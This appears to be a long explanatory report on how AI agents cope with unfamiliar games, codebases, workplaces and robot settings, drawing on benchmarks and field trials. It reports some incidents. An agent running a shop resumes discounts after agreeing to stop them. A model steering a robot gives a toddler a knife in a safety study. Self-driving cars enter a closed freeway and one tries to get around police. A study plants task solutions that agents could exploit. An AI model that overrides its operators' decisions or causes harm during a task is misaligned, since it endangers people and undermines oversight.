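The last step, the automatic stop, mattered most. In one level, the player has to refuel at stations that work only once. The model assumed it could reuse them, and without the stop it continued for 42 actions after its first wrong prediction, until it ran out of energy. Opus 4.7 had made the same kind of mistake in May, when it kept acting on a theory that the game had already contradicted.

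The check against past moves also guards against revisions that fit the current level but fail on earlier moves. In one game, a version without the check revised its program and did better on the current level, but the new program predicted only 65% of the earlier moves correctly, down from 98%. A person revising a theory in their head could easily forget old evidence in the same way.

Zeng and colleagues also tried MazeBench, a three-dimensional world with 256 rooms and 100 gems. In 36 hours, Schema with GPT-6 Astra collected 33 gems in about 28,000 actions. The 50 best human players collected a median of 29 gems and took about 66,000 actions on average. Early on, the agent learned that a player on ice keeps sliding until something stops them. About 25,000 actions later, it used this rule to plan a 38-move route through an ice maze it hadn't seen, and every prediction was correct.

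### Learning from repeated attempts

ARC Prize measures an agent's first encounter with a game. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how much agents improve when they play each game five or ten times. Its 20 text games have new rules, some of them deliberately counterintuitive. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. An agent that relies on what it knows about offices will do badly until it pays attention to what happens in the game.

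The researchers scaled the scores so that 100 is the best result they could prove or estimate for each game. They took each player's best attempt and averaged across games, counting the five hardest games more heavily:

| Player | Best attempt | Average attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Best human record in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 |
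| All human participants | 43.6 | 31.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 |

The leading agents did nearly twice as well as the average participant, though Li and colleagues conclude that top human players still reach higher scores. For each game, they picked the best of 21 to 30 people, so the top human scores may come from as many as 20 different players, while the agents' scores are averages over three runs. If people's scores follow a bell curve, the best of 25 will be about two standard deviations above the average.

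That comparison has its own problems. The participants were college students who couldn't use code, while the agents could write programs to test their ideas. Some participants may also have lost interest, since the two highest-scoring players in a game about predicting a machine's behaviour ran no tests in their last attempt.

The best human players seemed more willing than the agents to change their approach. After a worse attempt, the top three players in each game set a new personal best on the next try 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents using Opus 5. There were only 39 such cases among the human players, so this is tentative evidence. Several agents got stuck on strategies that partly worked. In a game about making gems, one agent decided after a few failures that more valuable gems were impossible to make, and kept making the ones it knew.

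### Raw records and summaries

An agent that plays a game repeatedly needs a way to carry experience from one attempt to the next. Li and colleagues compared several methods. The simplest gave the model the complete record of earlier attempts. Others had the model write lessons, rules or standard procedures after each attempt and keep only those.

With the model Kimi K3, the complete record gave the best overall results. With Opus 5, two of the methods that processed the record reached higher peak scores. When results were averaged over three models, the complete record had the highest average score and the most improvement from early to late attempts, but only the third-highest peak score.

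The gem game suggests why. An agent combined jade with opal and got worthless slag. It then wrote itself an instruction never to combine gems of that grade or the next one up, which ruled out combinations it hadn't tried, including one that would have worked. With the full record, the agent could have seen on a later attempt that only one combination had failed. Li and colleagues say this case doesn't prove that summarising caused the overall difference.

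Schema also summarises, since a program is a very compressed account of a game, and it does well. But it also keeps the full record and checks the program against that record after each change. The gem agent's problem was probably that it no longer had the evidence needed to correct its rule, rather than that the rule was short.

Opus 5's scores improved across attempts only when it kept some memory of earlier ones. Its general ability was the same throughout, so the improvement came from local experience.

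### New situations under the same rules

In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout change with each attempt while the rules stay the same. For example, one player has to choose dishes for a king whose tastes never change, but each attempt brings a new menu. The researchers compared how quickly agents improved in these games with how quickly they improved when exactly the same situation came up every time:

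| Model (in OpenCode) | Points gained per attempt, same situation | Points gained per attempt, new situation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.9 | 2.2 |

Sonnet 5 learned fastest when the details of the game stayed the same, but it learned less than half as fast when they changed. Opus 5 slowed by only about 14%. A model can improve in a fixed situation by remembering which choices worked, but to do well in a new one it needs to know why they worked. In one run, GPT-5 Mini kept serving the king the first dish on the menu, whatever it was. Opus 5 compared the dishes he had accepted and rejected, worked out which features he cared about, and then chose well from menus it had never seen.

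Qwen 3.8 Max was an exception to this pattern and improved slightly faster when the situations changed, as did GPT-5.6 Sol when it ran in OpenAI's own coding harness. Still, the results with OpenCode suggest that two agents can have the same amount of local experience, and even similar scores, but differ a lot in how much of that experience they can use in related situations.

### What the games leave out

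Marcus suspects that Astra will have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world, and that it will do best where answers can be verified. The games can't show whether that's right, because they favour reasoning over long experience. They have only a handful of possible actions, and their rules fit in a short description or a program. Solomonoff's bound implies that an ideal learner makes few mistakes in an environment like that. There is far more to learn in a hospital or a large company, and much of it is arbitrary.

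ARC Prize points out that its games are also deterministic (the same action in the same state always has the same effect) and closed (each game has a fixed goal). One wrong prediction is therefore enough to refute a theory, which is why Schema can stop at the first one. In a noisy environment, one wrong prediction is weak evidence, like one flip of the biased coin, and an agent that revised its theory after every unexpected result would never settle on one.

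Mistakes in games also do little harm, because players can undo moves, restart levels or experiment in creative mode, and the worst outcome is a lost game. Burke and Wills, by contrast, died after their supplies ran out. An agent that learns well by trying things may do much worse where a mistake can harm a patient or delete a customer's records.

Most of these games also involve no other people, and any characters follow fixed rules. The agent doesn't have to earn their trust, and they don't change their behaviour because a newcomer has arrived.

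Finally, players know there is a hidden rule and that the game contains everything they need to find it. A newcomer to an office may not realise there is anything to look for, and an agent working in real software can come across an important fact without using it.

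## How do AI agents cope with unfamiliar software and workplaces?

AI agents now do a lot of useful work in unfamiliar software and workplaces, but the people there would still reject much of what they produce. On the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance jobs, the best agent matched a professional on 2.5% of jobs in October 2025 and on 41.3% in November 2026. Agents usually have the general skills they need but miss local details, either because nobody has given them those details or because they don't use the ones they have.

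### Newcomers to METR's code

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, compared newcomers with insiders on five issues, which are reports of faults or requests for changes. The code belonged to METR, and its maintainers had dealt with the issues as part of their normal work. The researchers then gave the issues to agents running three models from 2024. They also timed outside contractors, all skilled professionals, on four of the tasks:

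| Task | Maintainer (minutes) | Contractor (minutes) | Times as long | Extra minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 | 81 | 16.2 | 76 |
| Issue 8 | 20 | 113 | 5.7 | 93 |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 | 69 | 13.8 | 64 |
| Issue 11 | 5 | 93 | 18.6 | 88 |

The contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, and their work wasn't always as good. The contractor on issue 8 spent nearly two hours on a solution that still needed changes before the maintainers would have accepted it.

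The agents succeeded about as often as expected from the contractors' times, but less often than expected from the maintainers' times. Issue 11, for example, required only simple comments in ten files. A maintainer finished it in about five minutes, but the agents failed in all of their roughly 30 attempts.

The contractors often didn't know a tool that the project used, or had to remind themselves of a statistical method. The agents knew the tools and methods but had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase. They had more relevant prior knowledge than the contractors but no more local experience.

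Local experience also helped people judge the work. When different maintainers scored the same solutions, their scores correlated at about 0.9, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for contractors. Maintainers took less than half as long as contractors to score each solution.

### Context as a one-time cost

The AI researcher Samuel Albanie attributes the gap mainly to onboarding, the period in which a new employee learns the code, the tools and the history of past decisions. The maintainers had already learned these things and could use that knowledge in all their later work, while the contractors had to learn them during a single task.

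Suppose an insider needs $t$ minutes for a task, and a newcomer needs another $C$ minutes to learn the context. The newcomer then takes

$$\frac{t + C}{t} = 1 + \frac{C}{t}$$

times as long. METR's figures fit this surprisingly well, because the extra time was between 64 and 93 minutes on every task, including the one that took a maintainer four times as long as the others. If $C$ is 80, a newcomer takes 17 times as long on a five-minute task but only 1.2 times as long on an eight-hour one.

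Longer tasks usually require more context, so $C$ won't stay at 80 minutes, but it probably grows more slowly than the task does. Someone who spends a month learning a codebase before doing a month's work in it takes twice as long as an insider, a much smaller handicap than the contractors had.

A second small comparison fits this. Annotators estimated how long each fix in SWE-bench Verified would take an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code. METR's contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four fixes estimated at under 15 minutes. They took two to three hours on two fixes estimated at one to four hours.

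That makes ten tasks, so the pattern could easily be a coincidence. Some of the gap may also have nothing to do with context. Albanie points out that METR's own staff are a selected group and may be unusually good at this kind of work.

A newcomer who stays has to learn the code only once. If that takes 80 minutes and each fix then takes five, the average over 16 fixes is ten minutes. An agent that starts every session with an empty context may have to relearn the code each time, unless its harness saves what it learned. But relearning may be quick, because a model can read a lot of code in a few minutes.

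Albanie thinks this speed will matter a lot once agents get the same information as staff. Agents usually don't see chat threads with other developers, emails, future plans or records of earlier work on the same machine. Much of this material is in formats meant for people, and sharing it creates security risks. Albanie expects companies to solve both problems because the information is so valuable. Agents would then get at least most of the benefit people get from onboarding.

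Naur's group B is a reason for doubt, because it had the documents and the original programmers' advice and still misunderstood the compiler. Whether agents would do better depends on how much of the important knowledge is written down and how well agents learn from what they read.

Most tests of software agents don't measure how well they cope with unfamiliar environments. METR (2026) cautioned in January that its own benchmark, which measures the length of tasks agents can complete, mostly uses isolated tasks that don't require knowledge of a particular codebase. Performance also depends on the kind of software. When agents had to work from what was on the screen, the tasks they could complete were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models were poor at seeing.

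### AI tools in code that developers knew well

In early 2025, METR also tested what happens when the person has years of local experience and the AI has none. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 246 tasks and 16 developers, who had worked on their projects for about five years on average. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools.

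The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected it to save them time, and afterwards they still believed it had. The slowdown was larger on tasks they said they already knew well. That makes sense if an expert's main advantage is local knowledge, because the expert then has to explain that knowledge to the tool or correct work done without it.

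The result is now mainly of historical interest. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which it started in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new developers took 4% less. Neither difference was statistically significant.

METR considers the new data very weak because the people who found AI most useful were the least willing to take part. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that might take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Developers who left an agent running while they did something else found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks the real speed-up was probably larger than the measured one, but can't say by how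 much.

### Fixes that pass the tests but not the review

A newcomer's code also has to suit the people who run the project. METR had four maintainers from three projects review 296 fixes from SWE-bench Verified, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. The share of AI-written fixes they would have merged was about 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the automated tests.

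The maintainers were also strict with human work, and would have merged only 68% of a sample of human fixes that their projects had accepted. METR adjusted for this by treating 68% as a score of 100%, so a model that got 34% of its fixes merged would score 50%. Without the adjustment, the gap is about 35 points.

Some of the rejected AI fixes didn't solve the problem or broke something else. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. A model can get better at this without learning anything about a particular project. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality.

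The comparison also put the models at one disadvantage, because each had a single attempt. A new human contributor normally gets comments and revises the work, which is how people learn a project's conventions. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents can't pass review. The newest model it tested dates from September 2025, and later ones may do better.

### Do agents learn from the documents they are given?

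CL-bench tests whether models can learn something new from a document and use it. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 sets of background material and 1,899 tasks based on them. The material includes the laws of an invented country, a new programming language and the manual for a drone delivery system. It averages about 10,400 tokens, or roughly 8,000 words. To check that a model couldn't rely on prior knowledge, the researchers removed the material, and the model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks.

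With the material, GPT-5.1, the best model at launch in February 2026, solved 23.7% of the tasks. Ten models averaged 17.2%. They did worst, at 11.8%, on tasks that required them to infer a law from data or work out what would happen in a simulated environment.

The answers were probably better than these scores suggest. A task counts as solved only if the answer meets every requirement, according to *CL-bench*, a guide to the test by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Each task has about 17 requirements. If a model met each one 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all 17 only about 24% of the time. Real failures probably cluster, but a model with a score like GPT-5.1's could still be getting most details right. That's good enough for some jobs, but one missed rule can ruin a legal filing or a drone's flight instructions.

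The missing details were usually in the text. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined to the task or its background material, and most of those were stated outright. It also tested twelve existing methods for helping models use such material, but none did much better than giving the model everything at once.

Information in real workplaces is less organized than in an expert's manual. *CL-bench Life* (2026) tested ten models on long group chats and scattered records of everyday activity, which resemble some of the material Albanie wants agents to have. The best model solved 19.3% of the tasks in April 2026. Access to the office chat would therefore have helped those models less than Albanie's argument suggests.

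Newer models have scored higher on a related test, though the two tests differ too much to show how much has changed. Surge AI, which sells training data, tests whether agents follow a company's written policies while using that company's internal tools. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest score, 52.3%.

### Solutions left in plain sight

An agent may also fail to use information that it finds for itself. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) tested this by planting the complete solution to each task where an agent was likely to see it. On two tests, the solution was in a file called "solution" in the agent's working folder. On AppWorld, where agents use simulated email, calendar and notes apps, it was available through a command described as returning the complete solution to the task.

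| Test | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | over 90% | under 7% |

The description of the AppWorld command appeared in 97.5% of runs by one model, gpt-oss-120b, but the model used the command in just 0.5% of them. It was solving only about 40% of the tasks on its own.

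Gick and Holyoak's students had a similar problem. They remembered the fortress story but didn't see that it applied to the tumour. The agents had an even easier connection to make. Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents look for information they expect to need and ignore the rest. That would be a serious weakness in a workplace, where a newcomer doesn't know in advance which facts will matter.

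On Terminal-Bench, when gpt-oss-120b had seen the planted solution, it used it 18% of the time at low reasoning effort and 46% at high effort. On AppWorld, extra reasoning made almost no difference. Giving agents a special file-editing tool made them solve more tasks but use the planted solution less often, perhaps because they went straight to editing without looking around.

Training on a narrow set of tasks had a similar effect. The researchers trained one copy of a model on AppWorld tasks and another on a broader range of command-line tasks. With one attempt at each AppWorld task, the first copy solved 44.2% and the second 34.5%. With ten attempts, the second did slightly better, solving 69.0% against 65.8%. It also used the planted solution more often. Practice in one environment seems to have given the first copy a good routine and made it less likely to try anything else.

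The rates may also be low because the models treated using the solution as cheating, but one result counts against this. The instructions that worked best with planted solutions told agents to investigate every file they found before continuing, and these instructions also gave the best results on the ordinary version of Terminal-Bench, which contained no solution to find. Looking around more carefully therefore helped even when cheating wasn't an issue.

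The three models in the study were well behind the best available, so the exact rates may be out of date. The agents that ARIA put in simulated worlds behaved very differently, since some looked for the logs of earlier attempts.

### Freelance jobs and research tasks

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests agents on projects that freelancers have already been paid to do, such as design, video and data work. People judge whether each result is at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent in November 2026 was Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), it scored about twice as high as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which both got about 21%.

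Agents have improved very quickly on the index, but that doesn't show that they can replace people with local experience. A freelancer is often a newcomer too, and the client has already written a brief and gathered the files. As in InnoCentive's contests, someone with local knowledge has done part of the work by stating the problem.

The best agent passes 45.9% of the tasks in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which covers long professional tasks in 55 industries. Its average score is 77.4%, so it seems to complete much of the work in many of the tasks it fails.

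In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Measured against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of general capabilities. A model's general score is therefore a poor guide to its performance in a particular workplace.

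Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. An Epoch employee has probably learned from colleagues' comments which findings the organisation considers important, and the models had no such feedback. But settling for a first attempt looks more like a general weakness than a lack of local knowledge.

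### A shop run by Claude

These tests end when the agent hands in its work. *Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an agent that worked in one place for about a month. Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the office chat, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work. Claudius kept notes because its context couldn't hold the shop's full history.

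Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, but the shop lost more than a fifth of its $1,000 in capital. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes at a loss. It also gave a discount to Anthropic's employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

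The discount is an example of local experience that didn't last. Claudius had the relevant fact and understood it when somebody explained it, but then went on as before. Its customers were also unusually difficult, since many enjoyed trying to trick it.

In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It had better records of its customers and could always see what it had paid for an item. Money-losing weeks became rare, and the shop opened branches in New York and London. Anthropic also added a second agent as Claudius's manager, but this helped less than the company had hoped. The manager approved about eight times as many requests for generous treatment of customers as it refused.

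Claudius had been quoting prices and delivery dates too hastily, and one of Anthropic's most useful changes was a procedure that made it research both before answering. Anthropic compares such procedures to institutional memory, because they protect a newcomer from mistakes others have already made. In this case people noticed the problem and wrote the rule. Anthropic also changed the model, tools and instructions together, so it is impossible to tell from the results how much of the improvement came from a more capable model.

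Claudius kept overlooking facts it almost certainly knew. It was ready to lock in a price for buying onions months ahead, until somebody mentioned that American law has banned trading in onion futures since 1958. It also offered to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

### Passing on skilled workers' know-how

AI can also give human newcomers some of the local experience they lack. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a business software company. The company gave them an AI system that followed their chats with customers and suggested replies and links to technical documents. Its developers had trained it on the company's past conversations, labeled to help it pick out the habits of the most successful workers.

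Workers with the system resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The less skilled and less experienced ones gained about 30%, while the most experienced gained little speed and the quality of their work fell slightly. New workers with the system reached in two months a level that others took more than six months to reach. The company introduced the system gradually instead of choosing workers at random, so the study compared people who already had it with similar people who didn't yet. This is weaker evidence than a randomized trial, but reasonably convincing with so many workers.

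The model belonged to the GPT-3 family, which is very weak by 2026 standards, so local data must have mattered much more than the model's ability to reason. The skilled workers' know-how was at least partly tacit, but nobody had to persuade them to write it down because their conversations already contained examples of it.

The workers seem to have learned from the suggestions as well as copied them. When the system broke down, those who had been using it still worked faster than before they got it. Less skilled workers also began to write more like skilled ones.

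The system helped most with moderately rare problems, which a typical worker had rarely seen but which appeared often enough in the company's records for the system to learn from them. It helped less with the rarest problems, because the records contained too few examples.

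## How do AI systems cope with unfamiliar physical settings?

General-purpose language models can now control robots in rooms they haven't seen before, but they are slow and often fail at tasks that need careful handling. Models trained on recorded robot movements tend to handle objects better, as long as the new setting resembles the ones they trained in. Some of the best results so far come from combining the two kinds of model.

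Customer-support workers' typed conversations record their know-how, but physical skill leaves much less of a record. Most people can carry a full pot across a kitchen, but few have written down how. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a contest between language models controlling simulated robots, in which one model recognised a pot but took hold of it awkwardly. When the prompt told it to grip the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands. A short instruction was enough in this case, but someone first had to notice that the model needed it.

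Physical trials are also slow. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), the robotics company XDOF can run 480 trials a day on six workstations. At that rate, it would take about 250 years to run 44 million trials, the number of training games AlphaZero played.

In physical settings, AI systems can misinterpret what their cameras show, and their mistakes can break things. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had language models steer a real robot dog to a table marked with a blue X. One model, Grok 4.1 Fast, saw the table reflected in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door until somebody stopped it. In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 walked the dog into a small rubbish bin that the model had seen and judged to be out of the way. The dog got a leg caught and dragged the bin for a couple of metres.

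### A humanoid robot and ten tasks

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests general reasoning in an unfamiliar body. Language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. They got a simple goal for each of ten tasks, such as watering every potted plant with a kettle.

Each model first practised a task five times, in a new scene each time, and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then made ten scored attempts in rooms with different lighting, layouts and details, such as another melody to play or another chess puzzle. Every scored attempt started from the same notes, so the model couldn't learn from one to the next.

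The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra succeeded in all 40 attempts at four tasks: playing a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor, and walking to a goal without disturbing a package. The other models also succeeded in every attempt at the walking task. Astra succeeded in only 21 of 60 attempts at the remaining six tasks.

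The models did worst with dishes and clothes. In 90 attempts, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. The models had certainly learned from pretraining where dishes and laundry go, so they probably had more trouble with gripping and placing than with working out what to do.

A model may also know the right thing to do but fail to recognise the situation it's in. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always behaved well when they answered only in text. When they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so failures would be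 less common in ordinary use.

Results on real machines are lower but rising quickly. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time on XDOF's 16 tasks for a two-armed robot, and GPT-6.2 Astra, tested two months later, succeeded 41.2% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no earlier model had managed in 143 valid attempts.

### Have the models practised with robots?

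These results are good evidence for general ability only if the models haven't already trained on robots. Playground, a firm that evaluates robot systems, suspects in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) that some have. It rates models on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of outscoring a rival on the same test. Language models control robots largely by writing code, and among older models, better coders were usually better with robots. GPT-6.2 Astra's rating is 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, which multiplies its odds by about nine. Claude Fable 5.2's is 190 points higher, which multiplies its odds by about three.

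Also adjusting for a broad intelligence index hardly changed this. Playground believes developers have started to train their models specifically for robots, although it says public results can't show where the extra skill comes from. Better spatial reasoning could be another source, since coding tests may not measure it well. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, notes that people first tried GPT-6 Astra on robots because it was so good at making 3D models. If Playground is right, though, part of the recent improvement is transfer from robot practice.

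### Retries and thinking time

Berman and colleagues invented a game called TwinFlipper so that no model could have seen it in training. The player uses pinball-style flippers to keep a ball in the air as long as possible. Newer, more capable Claude models did about as well as older ones on their first attempts, but improved much more on later attempts.

The learning had limits. In another test, a model had a map of a hallway but no camera, and had to plan a simulated robot dog's whole walk in advance. Claude Mythos Preview did well after one practice run, while Opus models needed several. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 completed any attempt, even after twenty practice runs.

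In simulation, retrying can make up for a lot of clumsiness. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on *RoboDojo*, a set of difficult tasks for two-armed robots. When the model was allowed ten times the usual number of steps, its success rate roughly tripled, to 81.9%. It could often see that a movement had failed and try a different one. The paper also tested the model on eight real robot set-ups, where extra steps were much less useful because of safety rules, mechanical limits and the need to act in time.

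AI models can also think too slowly to control a robot in real time. The Galbot team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) describes a simulated 30-second walk that took 250 decisions of about 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours in total. The simulation had to be paused while the model thought, whereas a real robot would have fallen over. When the joint team let the simulated world keep running, the model's view of it was sometimes out of date before it acted.

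Playground estimates that, in a related test on real robots, the best language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computation. Researchers disagree about how much this matters in the long run. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that a single large model might eventually do both the reasoning and the movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubted that Astra would take over everything, because it reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is too large to run on board a robot.

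### Learning from demonstrations

The main alternative is to record people doing the task. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist explains that somebody operates the robot remotely hundreds of times, and developers then train a model on the recordings. This passes on knowledge without anyone having to put it into words. By adding more demonstrations, the company Physical Intelligence got robots to insert a key and spread peanut butter using cameras alone, although the roboticist had expected both tasks to require a sense of touch.

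Many of these systems are vision-language-action models. Developers take a language model that can process images and train it further on robot recordings to turn a camera image and an instruction into movements. Williams describes the first such model, Google's RT-2, which learned from 130,000 demonstrations.

Physical Intelligence tested how well this kind of training carries over to unfamiliar homes in *π0.5* (2025). Its wheeled, two-armed robots collected about 400 hours of data, and the researchers varied the number of places the data came from between 3 and 104. They then tested the robots on chores, such as putting dishes in a sink and making a bed, in homes that were new to the robots. Performance generally improved with more training places. With all 104, the system did about as well as a version whose training included the test homes.

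So enough variety elsewhere replaced nearly all the benefit of local data. But most of the examples in the first stage of training came from other kinds of robots, laboratory recordings and the web. Without them, the model did much worse, even when it had trained on data from the test homes. As with the models that learned English before Python, broad prior knowledge substituted for a great deal of local data.

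Homes also have a lot in common, and the robot had practised the chores. A new home was therefore a fairly small change for it, much smaller than an operating theatre would be. It still had trouble with some unfamiliar drawer handles and with cabinets that were physically hard for it to open.

### A car factory

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, introduced on 10 November (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026), is another vision-language-action model. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, in which a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of loose bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. A second model kept track of the overall job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The two models succeeded 96% of the time.

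DeepMind didn't publish the number of attempts, so we can't tell how precise this figure is. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 80%, whereas with 960 successes in 1,000 attempts it would almost certainly be above 94%. DeepMind also didn't say how fast the robot worked or how long the trial lasted.

The robot had practiced this particular task before it moved to the real line. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports that Jeff Cardenas, who runs the robot's manufacturer, Apptronik, said its performance improved greatly after a few weeks of further training and fell only slightly after the move. A company would need far longer than those few weeks to program such a robot by hand for every possible position of a loose bracket.

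### Combining reasoning with trained movement

The Galbot team compared GPT-6 Astra and π0.5 in simulation, testing them separately and together. In the combined system, π0.5 proposed each movement and Astra either accepted it or substituted its own. The first two rows below show success rates, and the third shows scores out of 100 that include partial credit.

| Test | π0.5 alone | Astra alone | Both |
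|---|---|---|---|
| Ten RoboDojo tasks, two arms | 16% | 26% | 48% |
| Ten RoboLab tasks, one arm | 36% | 98% | 92% |
| Ten tasks with many-fingered hands | 44.2 | 16.6 | 61.6 |

Most of the RoboLab tasks involve picking up the right object and putting it in the right place. π0.5 had no training data for them, and Astra did better without π0.5. For the tasks with many-fingered hands, π0.5 had learned from 100 demonstrations of each task, and Astra alone did badly. It would push the object aside as it closed the fingers, or lift the object with only two fingers. The two did better together than either did alone, although Astra changed only about 12% of the movements, mostly after something had gone wrong, such as π0.5 missing or dropping an object.

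On these tests, reasoning was enough for simple grasps, and practice mattered more when the movement was difficult. Each system made only 50 attempts per test, but the differences were large.

Reasoning can also interfere with a trained skill. When Berman and colleagues had earlier language models supervise a different vision-language-action model on familiar kitchen tasks, every combination did worse than the trained model alone. Claude Mythos Preview, generally the strongest model in the study, overruled good movements more often than Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did. But on three new tasks that the trained model couldn't do at all, Mythos Preview solved a significant portion.

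Language models can also use demonstrations without further training. The joint team let GPT-6 Astra study recorded demonstrations and write notes, reference movements and small programs for itself. Its success rate on four humanoid tasks rose from 70.8% to 90.8%. The benefit shrank as tasks became less like the recordings. Recordings are also expensive to make on real robots.

### From simulation to real machines

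If a simulator has the wrong friction for a rubber fingertip, a robot trained in it may drop things in reality. Developers often deal with this through domain randomisation, which varies the friction, weights, lighting and delays at random during training so that the robot has to learn movements that work across the whole range. Real conditions then only need to fall within that range.

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes a controller that OpenAI trained entirely in simulation, on the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice. A standard algorithm chose each turn of the cube, and the controller only moved the fingers. The real hand completed 60% of moderately scrambled cubes and 20% of the hardest ones.

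The controller also learned while operating the hand. In simulated tests it got faster over the first few moves, and when the researchers wiped its memory partway through, it slowed down again for a while. It was apparently using those moves to find out how that particular hand behaved. Training in simulation had taught it how to pick up, within seconds, local facts that the training itself hadn't supplied.

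Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) reports that the company Skild AI got real robots to play soccer after more than 140 years of simulated play against themselves. Unlike AlphaZero, the robots had some human help because they began with drills based on human movements.

### Rare events on the road

Self-driving cars have far more real-world experience than any household robot. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) describes Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year for 60 years covers 720,000 miles, so the fleet has driven about as far as 375 such people would in their lifetimes.

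California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several had entered a section closed for construction. One had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, but it paused driverless freeway rides across the country.

The crash record is compatible with what happened at the closure, because most of the 270 million miles were ordinary driving. If a certain kind of closure comes up once in ten million miles, the fleet would have met it only about 27 times. Each closure also has its own arrangement of cones, lanes and police cars, which nobody can map in advance. Waymo maps its cities in detail, so its safety record reflects a lot of local knowledge, which is least useful when the road has changed. A human driver who had never seen police hold back traffic would probably guess what they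 wanted and wait.

### Advice for people with unpractised hands

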